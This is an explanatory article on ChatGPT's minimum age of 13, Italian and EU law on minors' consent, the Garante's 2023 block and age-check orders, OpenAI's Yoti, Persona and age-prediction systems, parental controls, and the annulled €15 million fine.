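# ChatGPT's minimum age and the Italian data protection authority's demands for age checks

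## ChatGPT's minimum age and the laws behind it

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and require users under 18 to have a parent or guardian's permission. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), temporarily blocked the service, partly because OpenAI did nothing to check users' ages. In 2024 it fined the company €15 million. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because the Garante lacked legal competence, without ruling on whether OpenAI had to check ages.

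### The rule in OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires users to be at least 13 or "the minimum age required in your country to consent to use the Services". Users under 18 also need parental permission. The wording was unchanged in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *AI model training data use* (2026), a page from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

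OpenAI says on its help page *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?* that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. A parent cannot waive this minimum age. Teachers may use ChatGPT with younger classes, but an adult has to operate it.

The clause about the user's country is harder to apply. The terms don't list the minimum age for each country, so users have to work out which law OpenAI means. Taken literally, the word "or" would let a user qualify by meeting either age. A country with a limit of 12 would then open ChatGPT to 12-year-olds, which contradicts the help page. The more natural reading is that the higher of the two ages applies.

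Users aged 13 to 17 also need a parent's permission, a condition that surprised some American schools when OpenAI repeated it in a guide for educators in September 2023. In *Teens Need Parent Permission to Use ChatGPT*, Young (2023) quoted a school technology officer who had not seen such a requirement in eighteen years in education. An OpenAI spokesperson told Young that the company considered parental consent "a best practice" because its audience was broader than education. He also confirmed that ChatGPT did not check whether teenagers had obtained it. Bard, Google's rival chatbot at the time, excluded everyone under 18.

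People who live in the European Economic Area (EEA, the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom accept a separate document, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. Its age clause adds the requirement that users under 18 ask their parent or guardian to read the terms with them. Residents of the EEA and Switzerland contract with an Irish company, OpenAI Ireland Ltd, while UK residents contract with an American one. For all of them, the law of the place where they live governs the terms, and disputes can go to their local courts. Elsewhere, California law applies and most disputes go to arbitration.

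So for a teenager in Italy, Italian law determines whether the agreement with OpenAI is binding. In a defence brief of March 2024, OpenAI argued that it required parental "permission" partly to support the validity of this contract. It said that it wanted teenagers to confirm that a parent had agreed, and that "permission" did not mean consent to data processing under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. The Garante summarised the brief in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine (Decision 755).

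### How the wording changed

When the Garante blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), dated 14 March, already set the minimum age at 13 and required parental permission for users under 18. The age clause did not yet mention the user's country, but a separate clause forbade users to send OpenAI personal information about children under 13 "or the applicable age of digital consent". This is the age at which a child can agree to an online service's use of personal data without a parent, and the phrase is some evidence of what OpenAI later meant by a country's minimum age.

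It is unclear whether OpenAI's terms required users to be 18 before 14 March 2023. OpenAI had made at least one other revision since the launch. CNBC found from web pages stored by the Internet Archive that the terms changed on 1 March, as Slashdot relayed in *OpenAI No Longer Relies On API Customer Data To Train ChatGPT*. *ChatGPT* (2023), an ethics paper from April 2023, mentions a "requirement to be 18 years old" to register, but it may well be describing a proposal. The same sentence adds identity checks by an independent third party, which OpenAI did not have, and discusses what the requirement "would, in theory" achieve.

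The evidence for a lower limit is no stronger. OpenAI told the Garante that, since launch day, its privacy notice had asked people to report by email any child under 13 who had supplied personal information. A company with a minimum age of 18 could publish the same notice, because American privacy law has special rules for children under 13. The minimum age in those months remains uncertain without an archived copy of the terms from that time.

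The country clause was in the terms by 31 January 2024, the effective date of a version from OpenAI (2024) that survives in a private copy. According to OpenAI's *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates*, new terms for Europe took effect on 15 February, and the Irish company became the provider for the EEA and Switzerland. The age clause outside Europe has not changed since, and its wording is identical in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), from December of that year, and the 2026 version.

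### The legal ages: 13, 16 and 18

The number 13 comes from American law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services that are aimed at children, or whose operators know they are dealing with a child, to obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. COPPA does not forbid children under 13 to use a chatbot, but a company that excludes them in its terms avoids having to collect and verify their parents' consent. That is probably why the limit, which Young called "pretty typical", is so common.

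Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and the person's consent is one of several. Article 8 sets the age at which a child can give that consent to an online service without a parent. The default is 16, but member states may set it as low as 13, and Italy chose 14. For a younger child, the holder of parental responsibility must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to verify this with the technology available.

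Article 8 applies only where a company relies on consent. OpenAI told the Garante that it relied instead on its contract with users to provide ChatGPT, and on "legitimate interests" (a legal basis that weighs a company's aims against people's rights) to train its models. By that argument, Italy's age limit of 14 did not apply to OpenAI's use of children's data. The Garante's charge under Article 8 eventually failed.

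Some companies include the European age in their terms anyway. Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, requires users to be at least 13, or 16 in Europe, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of its young users. A 14-year-old in Italy can immediately tell that this rule excludes them. OpenAI's country clause may have a similar effect in states that kept the default age of 16, but only for readers who know that the clause refers to digital consent.

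The age of 18 comes from contract law. In Italy, as in most countries, people acquire full legal capacity at 18, and a contract that a minor makes alone can generally be annulled. Article 8 of the GDPR expressly does not affect national rules on children's contracts. A 15-year-old in Italy can therefore validly consent to the use of their data but is still too young to make a fully binding agreement with the company that uses it. OpenAI requires parental permission to address this limit on minors' contracts.

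### Italy's AI law and children under 14

Law 132 of 2025, which came into force on 10 October 2025, made Italy the first EU member state with a general law on AI, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025). Article 4(4) adds a requirement that children under 14 have the consent of whoever holds parental responsibility for them, both to access AI technologies and for the data processing that follows.

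The word "access" makes this different from Article 8 of the GDPR. A company can avoid Article 8 by relying on a legal basis other than consent. That probably would not remove the need for a parent's consent to access, which does not depend on the company's reason for using data. Earlier versions of the bill, in texts from the Senate and the Italian Parliament, dealt only with access. The final law added data processing and a reference to the GDPR and Italy's privacy code. A company might argue that the whole paragraph therefore only restates existing data protection law. The separate mention of access weighs against that reading but does not rule it out.

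The provision allows a child of any age to use an AI system if a parent consents. *Le norme italiane sull'Intelligenza Artificiale*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes it as a ban on under-14s using AI systems, which the law's text does not support.

In *L'accesso dei minori di età ai sistemi di Intelligenza artificiale*, Montinaro (2025) explains that minors can consent to data processing on their own from age 14, subject to legal safeguards. The law also requires companies to explain their data processing in clear and simple language. Montinaro also asks whether consumer law does enough for minors who choose to use generative AI, given the risks of manipulation and emotional dependence. A minimum age for consent does little to reduce either risk once a child is using the system.

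### Four users in Italy

The examples below show how each rule applies to four people who live in Italy and want a personal ChatGPT account.

| Age | OpenAI's European terms | Italian law |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | No account, even if a parent agrees | Needs a parent's consent for access and data processing |
| 13 | Probably no account until 14; on a looser reading, an account with parental permission | Needs a parent's consent for access and data processing |
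| 15 | Needs parental permission and must ask the parent to read the terms too | Can consent to data processing alone, but lacks full capacity to contract |
| 18 | Needs no permission | Has full capacity and needs no parent's consent |

OpenAI's rules are stricter than Italian law for 12-year-olds. A parent's consent would satisfy Law 132, but OpenAI would still refuse the child an account.

It is unclear whether a 13-year-old in Italy can use ChatGPT with a parent's permission. Since Law 132 took effect, a person in Italy can use an AI system without a parent's consent from the age of 14, which fits OpenAI's phrase about the age required "to consent to use the Services" rather well. If the higher age prevails, the child must wait until 14. Yet OpenAI's general statements give 13 as the limit with no exception for Italy, and the age screen it introduced there in April 2023 turned away only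 people who declared an age below 13. That screen is weak evidence of what the terms mean now, because it predates both the country clause and Law 132. A parent who read only the help page would conclude that the child could sign up with permission.

Italian data law lets the 15-year-old decide alone about personal data, while OpenAI wants a parent involved in the contract. Parental permission is no longer needed at 18. *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that OpenAI also removes its teen protections from an account once it identifies the holder as an adult.

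### Kinds of age check, and the Garante's powers

These rules have little effect on a child who gives a false age unless someone checks it. An **age gate** is a screen that admits or refuses users based on the age they declare. It costs little and collects almost no new data, but a 12-year-old can pass it by entering an earlier year of birth.

**Age verification** is a check of someone's age against evidence, such as an identity document, but the Garante uses the term for any check that goes beyond the user's word. This includes **age estimation**, in which software calculates a person's probable age from a facial image. Estimation doesn't require a document, but an error of a year or two is enough to confuse a child of 12 with one of 13. OpenAI has since added age prediction, which infers from how someone uses an account whether they are probably under 18 (*Age prediction in ChatGPT*).

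Verifying a user's age does not confirm parental permission, the other half of OpenAI's rule. A passport can prove that a user is 15, but not that a parent has agreed to the account. Confirming permission takes a separate step that involves the parent.

The Garante is a public body that enforces the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in Italy. It can open an investigation on its own initiative, as it did with ChatGPT. Article 58 of the GDPR empowers it to demand information from a company, order changes to how the company handles personal data, and restrict or ban that handling temporarily or permanently. It can also impose fines. In urgent cases its president can issue an order alone, which is how the March 2023 block began.

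The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, has no general power to set a minimum age for software, so it had to base its demand for age checks on the GDPR's data protection rules. It relied mainly on Articles 24 and 25, which require a company to take technical and organisational measures suited to the risks of its data processing. It argued that children face particular risks. OpenAI replied that neither the GDPR nor Italian law required an age verification mechanism.

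## The 2023 block and the conditions for lifting it

The Garante began investigating ChatGPT because of a data leak unrelated to children. On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some users see the titles of strangers' conversations, and possibly the first message of a newly created conversation. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit cards.

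The fault was in an open-source program that OpenAI used to fetch user data through a shared pool of connections. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it, even if that request came from another user. A change OpenAI made to its server that morning sharply increased the number of cancellations.

OpenAI fixed the fault the same day and emailed everyone whose data it might have exposed, including 440 people in Italy. It reported the leak to the Irish data protection authority but not to the Garante, which learned of it from the press. According to the Garante's Decision 755, its investigation also covered how OpenAI collected data and the absence of any age check.

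### Order 112

On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an urgent order (Order 112) that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four grounds:

- OpenAI gave no privacy information to users or to other people whose data it collected.
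- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's answers about people were sometimes wrong, which made OpenAI's processing of their data inaccurate.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum age of 13.

On the last ground, the Garante reasoned that without a filter, children under 13 could receive answers wholly unsuited to their development and self-awareness. It was applying OpenAI's own minimum age. The lawyer Scudiero argued in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante* (2023) that the limit should have been at least 14, the age of digital consent under Italian rules.

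Age came last among the grounds for the ban and in the Garante's press statement, available in English as Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*. But it affected the ban's scope. According to Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, an unofficial machine translation of the order, the Garante extended the ban to everyone in Italy because OpenAI had no age verification and, "in any case", because of the violations as a whole. OpenAI could hardly stop processing only children's data without knowing which users were children. But the words "in any case" suggest that the other grounds would have been enough for a general ban.

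The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. It did not expressly tell OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. Ignoring the order could have led to criminal penalties as well as fines. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, which became the first Western country to ban ChatGPT temporarily, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023). The company had 20 days to tell the Garante what it had done and to answer the alleged violations.

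OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, only a representative. Scudiero pointed out that each of the other national authorities could therefore also act alone, and hoped they would find a common response. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, later set up a task force on ChatGPT, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reported.

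### Earlier orders against TikTok and Replika

The Garante had already used an urgent block to make the video platform TikTok check ages in early 2021, and lifted it only after the company promised stronger checks, Scudiero recalled. VareseNews' *Minori sui social, dopo TikTok anche Facebook e Instagram nel mirino* (2021) reported that the Garante also asked Facebook that January how a ten-year-old had apparently joined both Facebook and Instagram.

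The closer precedent is the case of Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend, mentor or romantic partner. Eight weeks before Order 112, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) barred Replika's American developer, Luka, from processing the data of users in Italy. Replika's terms had the same age rule as OpenAI's, but users gave only a name, an email address and a gender to open an account.

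The two orders use nearly identical wording about unsuitable answers and about extending the ban to all users, so the Garante probably reused its earlier text. It had stronger evidence against Replika. Journalists had tested the app, and app store reviewers had complained of sexual content. The Garante also established that Replika did not block users who explicitly said they were minors. Order 112 contains no example of ChatGPT giving a child an unsuitable answer.

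Replika's ban also lasted longer. The Garante agreed to suspend it only on 22 June 2023, more than four months after imposing it, and on stricter terms that required Luka to plan how to keep out everyone under 18. In its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante found that Luka had broken the GDPR and fined the company. The published text omits the amount, and Luka's appeal was pending at the time.

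In that decision, the Garante reasoned that Luka offered Replika only to adults, so any data it collected from children was more than it needed. Better age checks would have prevented this. The Garante dropped the charge about children's consent because a company did not need a legal basis for serving children if it did not offer them the service. OpenAI's position was different because its terms expressly allowed teenagers to use ChatGPT.

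### Why the order was urgent

The Garante's president may act alone only when a matter is too urgent to wait for a meeting of its four-member board. An order issued this way lapses unless the board ratifies it within thirty days. In Order 112, issued four months after ChatGPT became public, Stanzione cited this rule and stated that its conditions were met, but did not explain why.

On a mailing list hosted by the Polytechnic University of Turin, one participant objected that the reasons for such extraordinary urgency were neither known nor stated. Antonio (2023) replied on 2 April, suggesting that the leak was the likely reason, since the Garante's press statement referred to it. The leak may well explain the timing, but it is a weak justification, because OpenAI had fixed the fault ten days before the order and Order 112 does not mention the leak.

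The board ratified the order on 8 April, well within the limit. The Garante came closest to an explanation in a press release of 12 April, when it said the urgency would end once OpenAI met its conditions. This implies that the urgent problem was OpenAI's continuing use of people's data without safeguards, but it does not explain why the board could not have met first.

### Order 114

OpenAI offered on 3 April to meet the Garante, and its senior managers spoke to the board by video two days later. On 6 and 7 April it wrote to offer cooperation and ask the Garante to lift the ban. The board ratified the ban, but on 11 April it agreed to suspend it on conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) (Order 114) set nine requirements. Points 1 to 6 covered privacy notices, people's rights over their data and the legal basis for training. Points 7 and 8 covered age, and point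 9 required a public information campaign, which later contributed to OpenAI's fine.

Point 7 required an age gate by 30 April. Everyone connecting from Italy, including people who already had accounts, had to pass through it the first time they used the reopened service. It had to exclude people under 18 (*minorenni*), based on the age they declared. The official English version says "underage users", which could also mean users below OpenAI's minimum age of 13. The press release of 12 April supports the under-18 reading, because it required new users to declare that they were adults.

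Point 8 required OpenAI to submit an age verification plan by 31 May and start implementing it by 30 September. The system had to keep out children under 13 and any older minor who lacked the express consent of the person with parental responsibility.

Point 7 therefore excluded all teenagers, while point 8 would later admit those whose parents agreed. Excluding them all makes sense as a temporary measure, because an age gate cannot establish whether a parent has agreed. But the Garante did not explain the difference, and may have drafted point 7 loosely.

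The suspension of the ban depended only on points 1 to 7, so ChatGPT could return to Italy five months before OpenAI had to start verifying users' ages.

### The age gate of April 2023

ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline. OpenAI described its new age gate in a note to the Garante that day, which Decision 755 summarises. New users had to enter a date of birth. The system refused an account to anyone whose stated date of birth made them younger than 13 and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that they had a parent's consent.

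Existing users only had to declare, in a "welcome back" window, that they were over 18, or that they were at least 13 and had parental consent, The Next Web reported.

The table compares this gate with the two requirements, assuming that everyone answers truthfully.

| User | Point 7, read literally | OpenAI's gate | Point 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No access | No access | No access |
| 13 to 17, parent has not agreed | No access | No access | No access |
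| 13 to 17, parent has agreed | No access | Access if the teenager confirms the agreement | Access if the parent expressly agrees |
| 18 or over | Access | Access | Access |

OpenAI's age gate in effect applied the company's own terms, admitting teenagers who had parental permission. Point 7 would have kept those teenagers out until the verification system was ready.

The Garante allowed ChatGPT to reopen anyway. It acknowledged "the steps forward made by OpenAI" and called on the company to introduce age verification and run the information campaign. The law firm Lewis Silkin's note *At the speed of AI* (2023) described this announcement as much more conciliatory than the one in March. The Garante's later charge over age checks concerned the situation on 30 March 2023, before the gate existed, so it did not address whether the gate met point 7.

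### How a false birth date defeats the gate

In May 2023, an 11-year-old in Italy who tried to open an account with her real date of birth would have been refused. If she claimed to be 14, she would have had to confirm that she had a parent's consent, but she could have done so without involving a parent. If she claimed to be 20, she would not have had to confirm consent at all.

An age gate can at least make it harder for users to try again after being refused. In June 2023, the Garante required Replika to have a "cooling-off period" to stop minors from entering a new date of birth straight after a refusal. Luka set the period at 24 hours and enforced it by recognising the user's account details and storing a cookie, a small file that identifies a returning browser. Order 114, issued two months before the Replika conditions, had no such requirement.

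The Garante later tested this system and described its weaknesses in the 2025 decision. After being refused, a user in private browsing mode could register with a different email address, even a nonexistent one. A child who had lied to get in could also change the birth date in their profile to the real one and keep using Replika. The app asked users to confirm they were adults if they plainly said they were under 18, but it did not react to less direct signs.

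These faults were in Luka's system and do not prove that OpenAI's had the same ones. The second is easy to fix by rechecking access whenever users change their date of birth. The first is harder to avoid in any check that relies on declared ages, because a child who returns with a new browser session and a new email address looks like a new user.

### The objection that no reliable check existed

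Critics doubted that OpenAI could solve the problem by asking for more than the user's word. Scudiero wrote on 1 April 2023 that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to verify minors' ages online. TikTok had promised in 2021 to consider using AI to identify children under 13. Scudiero expected OpenAI to face the same paradox, in that it might have to monitor its users' behaviour and process more of their data to satisfy a data protection authority. It would also have to limit the risk of wrong automated decisions.

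The Garante answered this kind of objection in Decision 755. It accepted that no common standard guaranteed an effective check and that the European debate was still going on. But it considered that neither fact excused OpenAI from making a reasonable effort to reduce the risks to children with the technology available.

This is a good answer for the period before the block, when OpenAI did not ask for a date of birth even though age gates were cheap and already common. It is less useful for point 8, because "reasonable effort" does not specify how much error is acceptable or how much data a company may collect to reduce it.

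OpenAI told the Garante that it had complied with points 7 and 8 voluntarily, to go beyond normal market practice. "Voluntarily" is an odd description of the age gate, since the Garante had made it a condition for suspending the ban, though OpenAI could fairly say that it had never accepted a legal duty to verify ages.

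## How OpenAI has checked users' ages

On 31 May 2023, the deadline in point 8 of Order 114, OpenAI sent the Garante its ideas for going beyond the age that users declared. It listed five options:

- a check by an outside company
- SPID, the digital identity that Italians use to log in to public services
- artificial intelligence
- a credit card check, combined with another method
- ways of confirming parental consent, such as specific questions

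OpenAI added that Europe had no agreed position on age checks. The Garante replied on 22 June that it was open to further discussion, but that OpenAI had to choose one or more methods itself by September. According to the Garante's Decision 755, this followed from accountability, the GDPR principle that a company is responsible for complying and must be able to show that it does. OpenAI therefore had to build a system without knowing whether the Garante would accept it.

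### The Yoti system

On 29 September 2023, a day before it had to start verifying ages, OpenAI told the Garante that it had chosen Yoti, a company that specialises in age and identity checks. Users in Italy would be able to prove their age in three ways. They could give Yoti an identity document and a photograph once, through its app, and then scan a QR code on OpenAI's website. They could take a selfie and let Yoti's software estimate their age. Or they could scan a document and take a selfie, and Yoti would automatically compare the two.

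After a short trial, OpenAI dropped the reusable identity in the Yoti app from this list and added a credit card check. It had made these changes by 20 November, when it answered further questions from the Garante. The table shows the revised system.

| Method | What the user supplies | What Yoti keeps | What reaches OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age estimation | A selfie, taken through Yoti's app or website | Nothing; it deletes the photo immediately | A session number and the result |
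| Identity document scan | A passport, driving licence or identity card | The data until the session ends, or for up to 25 hours if the user does not finish | A session number and the result |
| Credit card | A card in the user's name, for a temporary £0.30 transaction | No period stated | A session number and the result |

For the card check, Yoti only asked for authorisation of the £0.30 payment. That shows the card works, but a child could pass with a parent's card unless Yoti also checked who was using it. This may be why OpenAI had paired the card with another method in its May list.

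The November description of the document scan mentions only the document and the date of birth on it, but Yoti probably also compared the document with the user's face. In *ChatGPT Age verification issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user described uploading two images of an identity card and then having to scan their face. The check kept returning this user to the start without confirming the result, and the prompt to complete it reappeared every day.

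Users could start using ChatGPT before passing the check. OpenAI gives customers in Italy 60 days to complete it. In another forum thread, *Account disabled*, a user quoted an email in which OpenAI said it had disabled their account because they had not verified their age within 60 days of signing up.

This grace period means that an 11-year-old who gave a false date of birth could use ChatGPT for 60 days before facing any check stronger than the age gate. One reply in the thread advised the user to open a new account and verify that one instead. A child who opened a new account without verifying it would presumably get another 60 days.

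### What an error of 1.79 years means

OpenAI told the Garante that Yoti's age estimates had a mean absolute error of 1.79 years, which means they were too high or too low by an average of 1.79 years. This figure does not directly show how many children would pass as adults, but a simple model can give a rough estimate.

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the software is no more likely to guess too high than too low, the mean absolute error equals the standard deviation multiplied by √(2/π). A mean absolute error of 1.79 years therefore gives a standard deviation of about 2.24 years. To estimate that someone who has just turned 15 is 18 or over, the software would have to guess at least three years too high, which is 1.34 standard deviations. This would happen to about 9% of people that age.

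A company can reduce this number by requiring a higher estimated age, such as 21, and sending everyone estimated to be younger to another check. The next table shows the share of people at each exact age who would pass.

| Real age | Pass mark of 18 | Pass mark of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 33% | 4% |
| 19 | 67% | 19% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 96% |

The higher pass mark stops nearly all 15-year-olds, but about 81% of 19-year-olds would then have to show a document or a card. The same problem is worse at OpenAI's minimum age of 13. A pass mark of 13 would let through about a third of children who had just turned 12.

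These figures are an illustration and do not measure Yoti's performance. Real errors vary with a person's age and may be mostly overestimates or mostly underestimates. If the software tended to overestimate young teenagers' ages, more of them would pass than the model predicts.

In a July white paper, Yoti (2025) uses a more relevant measure, the proportion of 13- to 17-year-olds whom its software correctly places below an age threshold. This shows how many minors the system catches, though the result depends heavily on the threshold. Yoti also says that the software is accurate across gender and skin tone, and that it cannot match a face to others in a database because the company never trained it to recognise faces.

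### Teenagers and their parents

Even a perfect age estimate would not show whether a 15-year-old had a parent's permission, which point 8 also required. As OpenAI described them, none of the three Yoti methods involved a parent.

OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time* is the clearest evidence of how the company handles teenagers in Italy. Under these instructions, adults have to verify themselves, while users aged 13 to 17 need a parent or guardian to complete the check using the teenager's email address. The instructions do not require evidence that the adult is the child's parent or guardian, so an older friend might be able to do it.

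If an account is still active, it appears that only the teenager can verify their age. OpenAI says that parents cannot do it on their behalf, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* mentions verification by a guardian only for deactivated accounts. Read literally, these pages mean that a 15-year-old who verifies on time may never have to involve a parent, while one who is late must. This difference has no obvious reason and may simply result from the use of separate companies for the two checks.

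### Age prediction

Yoti's checks required users to do something, whereas the age prediction system OpenAI announced in September 2025 relies on how they use ChatGPT. OpenAI conceded in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". It launched the system on 20 January 2026, as it announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

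The system looks at signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, their pattern of use and the age of the account. For example, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live*, a new account used in the evening to discuss homework and video games looks different from a three-year-old account used in the morning for tax questions. This suggests that the system might mistake a parent who uses ChatGPT to help with homework for a teenager.

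A prediction can change over time, and it can override the date of birth a user gave when signing up. If the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the protections for under-18s. This is similar to raising the pass mark in the example above, because it catches more teenagers but misclassifies more adults.

A user the system classifies as under 18 keeps their account but moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced on 18 August 2026. It has no advertisements and reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes extreme dieting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version reminds users to take breaks and can direct students who want quick homework answers to guided questions.

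OpenAI's help page describes age prediction only as a way to tell whether a user is under 18. If the system correctly identifies a 12-year-old as a minor, the child gets the teenage version, although OpenAI's terms do not allow them to use ChatGPT. Age prediction therefore does little to enforce the minimum age of 13, and it does not show whether a parent has given permission.

An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version can appeal through Persona, another identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It checks the date of birth on the document and compares the document's photograph with the selfie. Users can cover the document number before uploading. If Persona confirms that they are 18 or over, OpenAI removes the protections and stops predicting their age. Adults who don't want to verify their age can keep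 using the teenage version, unless a separate check is mandatory, as in Italy.

### The arrival in Italy and the change from Yoti to Persona

OpenAI took much longer to introduce age prediction in the European Union than it had announced. In January 2026 it promised a launch there "in the coming weeks", to allow for regional requirements. In May, OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), a set of proposals for lawmakers, said that the system would come to the EU "soon". On 18 August the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *OpenAI* that the system had still not launched there, and that the teenage version in the EU relied entirely on the ages users declared. It also noted that EU law closely regulates the automated profiling of minors, which may explain the delay. OpenAI again promised a launch within weeks.

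OpenAI had probably introduced age prediction in Italy by late November 2026. By then, it had removed the line about a later EU launch from its help page. On the same page, it told users in Italy that verifying their age through Persona would exempt them from age prediction, which they would not need if the system did not operate there. The exact start date is unclear for both Italy and the rest of the EU.

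Italy's age check remained mandatory after OpenAI introduced age prediction, but Persona replaced Yoti as the company that carries it out. OpenAI was still using Yoti around October 2025, according to *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The change may have come with the launch of age prediction, because Console & PC Gaming described a help page from early 2026 that named Persona and gave users in Italy 60 days to verify. Console & PC Gaming reported that users who missed the deadline would lose certain features, whereas OpenAI's current instructions refer to deactivated accounts.

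In late 2026, a new user in Italy declares a date of birth, may have their age predicted, and has to pass a check by Persona to keep the account. Persona may ask for both a selfie and an identity document. If the user misses the deadline and OpenAI deactivates the account, they can recover it through a separate check by the payments company Stripe. The Stripe check does not change whether OpenAI treats them as a teenager, so an adult in the teenage version must verify their age again with Persona to have the protections removed.

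Persona's check is more intrusive than Yoti's was. Yoti deleted selfies immediately and document data within 25 hours, while Persona can keep both for up to seven days. Yoti sent OpenAI only a session number and the result. Persona also sends a date of birth or an estimated age, although OpenAI does not receive the selfie or document.

### Parental controls

OpenAI announced parental controls alongside its plan for age prediction in September 2025, and called the controls the most reliable safeguard for families in the meantime. A parent links their account to the account of a teenager aged 13 or older through an email invitation. The parent can then turn off features such as memory, which lets ChatGPT retain details from past conversations, and set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT.

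*ChatGPT e minori, OpenAI introduce nuovi controlli* (Ripoli, 2026) also lists settings for turning off voice mode and managing image generation. Parents cannot read the conversations, but they receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of a serious risk of suicide or self-harm. A human reviewer checks each alert before OpenAI sends it. Since August, alerts have also covered eating disorders.

The controls are separate from the parental permission in OpenAI's terms. A teenager can use ChatGPT without linking to a parent, and can end the link at any time. A linked account is some evidence that an adult knows about the teenager's use, but an unlinked account does not mean that a parent has refused permission. The controls depend on the teenager's cooperation, so they are least useful for a child who has lied about their age and does not want a parent to know about the account.

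The reliability of the alerts to parents is also in doubt. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that assesses technology for children, tested them with an hour-long conversation about self-harm, and no alert reached the parents, according to Le Recul's *ChatGPT et les ados* (2026). One test cannot show how often alerts fail, but they are meant for conversations like this. At the end of October OpenAI announced alerts for more situations, including one for parents when it suspends a teenager's account over repeated discussions of violence. *ChatGPT*, an article on the news site Punto Informatico, presented the changes as a response to Common Sense Media's criticism and to American lawsuits.

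### Accuracy and privacy

OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults complained soon after the launch that the system had put them in the teenage version. These complaints show that such mistakes happen, but not how common they are. The opposite mistake is harder to notice because a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to complain. Public complaints will therefore make the system look stricter than it is.

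Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in, and called for external testing. OpenAI partly addresses logged-out use by applying more protective settings, because it knows little about those users' ages. To detect false ages, it relies on age prediction. In October it added more behavioural signals to the prediction system, but this does not show outsiders how many teenagers the system misses.

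Proton's *ChatGPT for Teens* calls the system "AI surveillance" because it classifies people by what they discuss and when. Proton sells privacy services, so it has an interest in this argument, but its description of the signals matches OpenAI's. Scudiero predicted much the same problem in 2023. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* adds that the appeal relies on biometric checks of users' faces, though OpenAI doesn't plainly call them that.

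OpenAI argues in its European blueprint that age prediction can distinguish teenagers from adults while collecting as little sensitive data as possible. Most adults never have to show a document, and the rest show it to Persona. Users can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction, or avoid prediction by verifying their age where that option is available. Verification is a poor option for users concerned about privacy, since they would have to give Persona a selfie or an identity document.

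OpenAI's argument is reasonable for countries where age prediction spares most people an identity check. It is much weaker in Italy, where users have to verify their age anyway and prediction adds profiling until they pass Persona's check.

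## The €15 million fine and its annulment

The Garante fined OpenAI mainly for how the company ran ChatGPT before the block of March 2023, when the service had no age gate. It sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024, received a written defence in March and heard the company's representatives on 11 April. In Decision 755, dated 2 November 2024, it found five breaches of the GDPR, including the lack of age checks.

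### The finding on age checks

The Garante started from OpenAI's legal basis for using people's data, which was its contract with users to provide ChatGPT. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a company that relies on a contract must be able to show that the contract exists, that it is valid under national law, and that the company needs the data to perform it. Otherwise it should consider another legal basis.

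OpenAI required teenagers to have a parent's permission, partly to make its contracts with them valid. But before the block it did not check users' ages or whether a parent had agreed, so it could not show that these contracts were valid.

The Garante concluded that OpenAI had broken Articles 24 and 25(1) of the GDPR because it had no measures to ensure that sign-ups complied with the regulation and had not built the necessary safeguards into the sign-up process.

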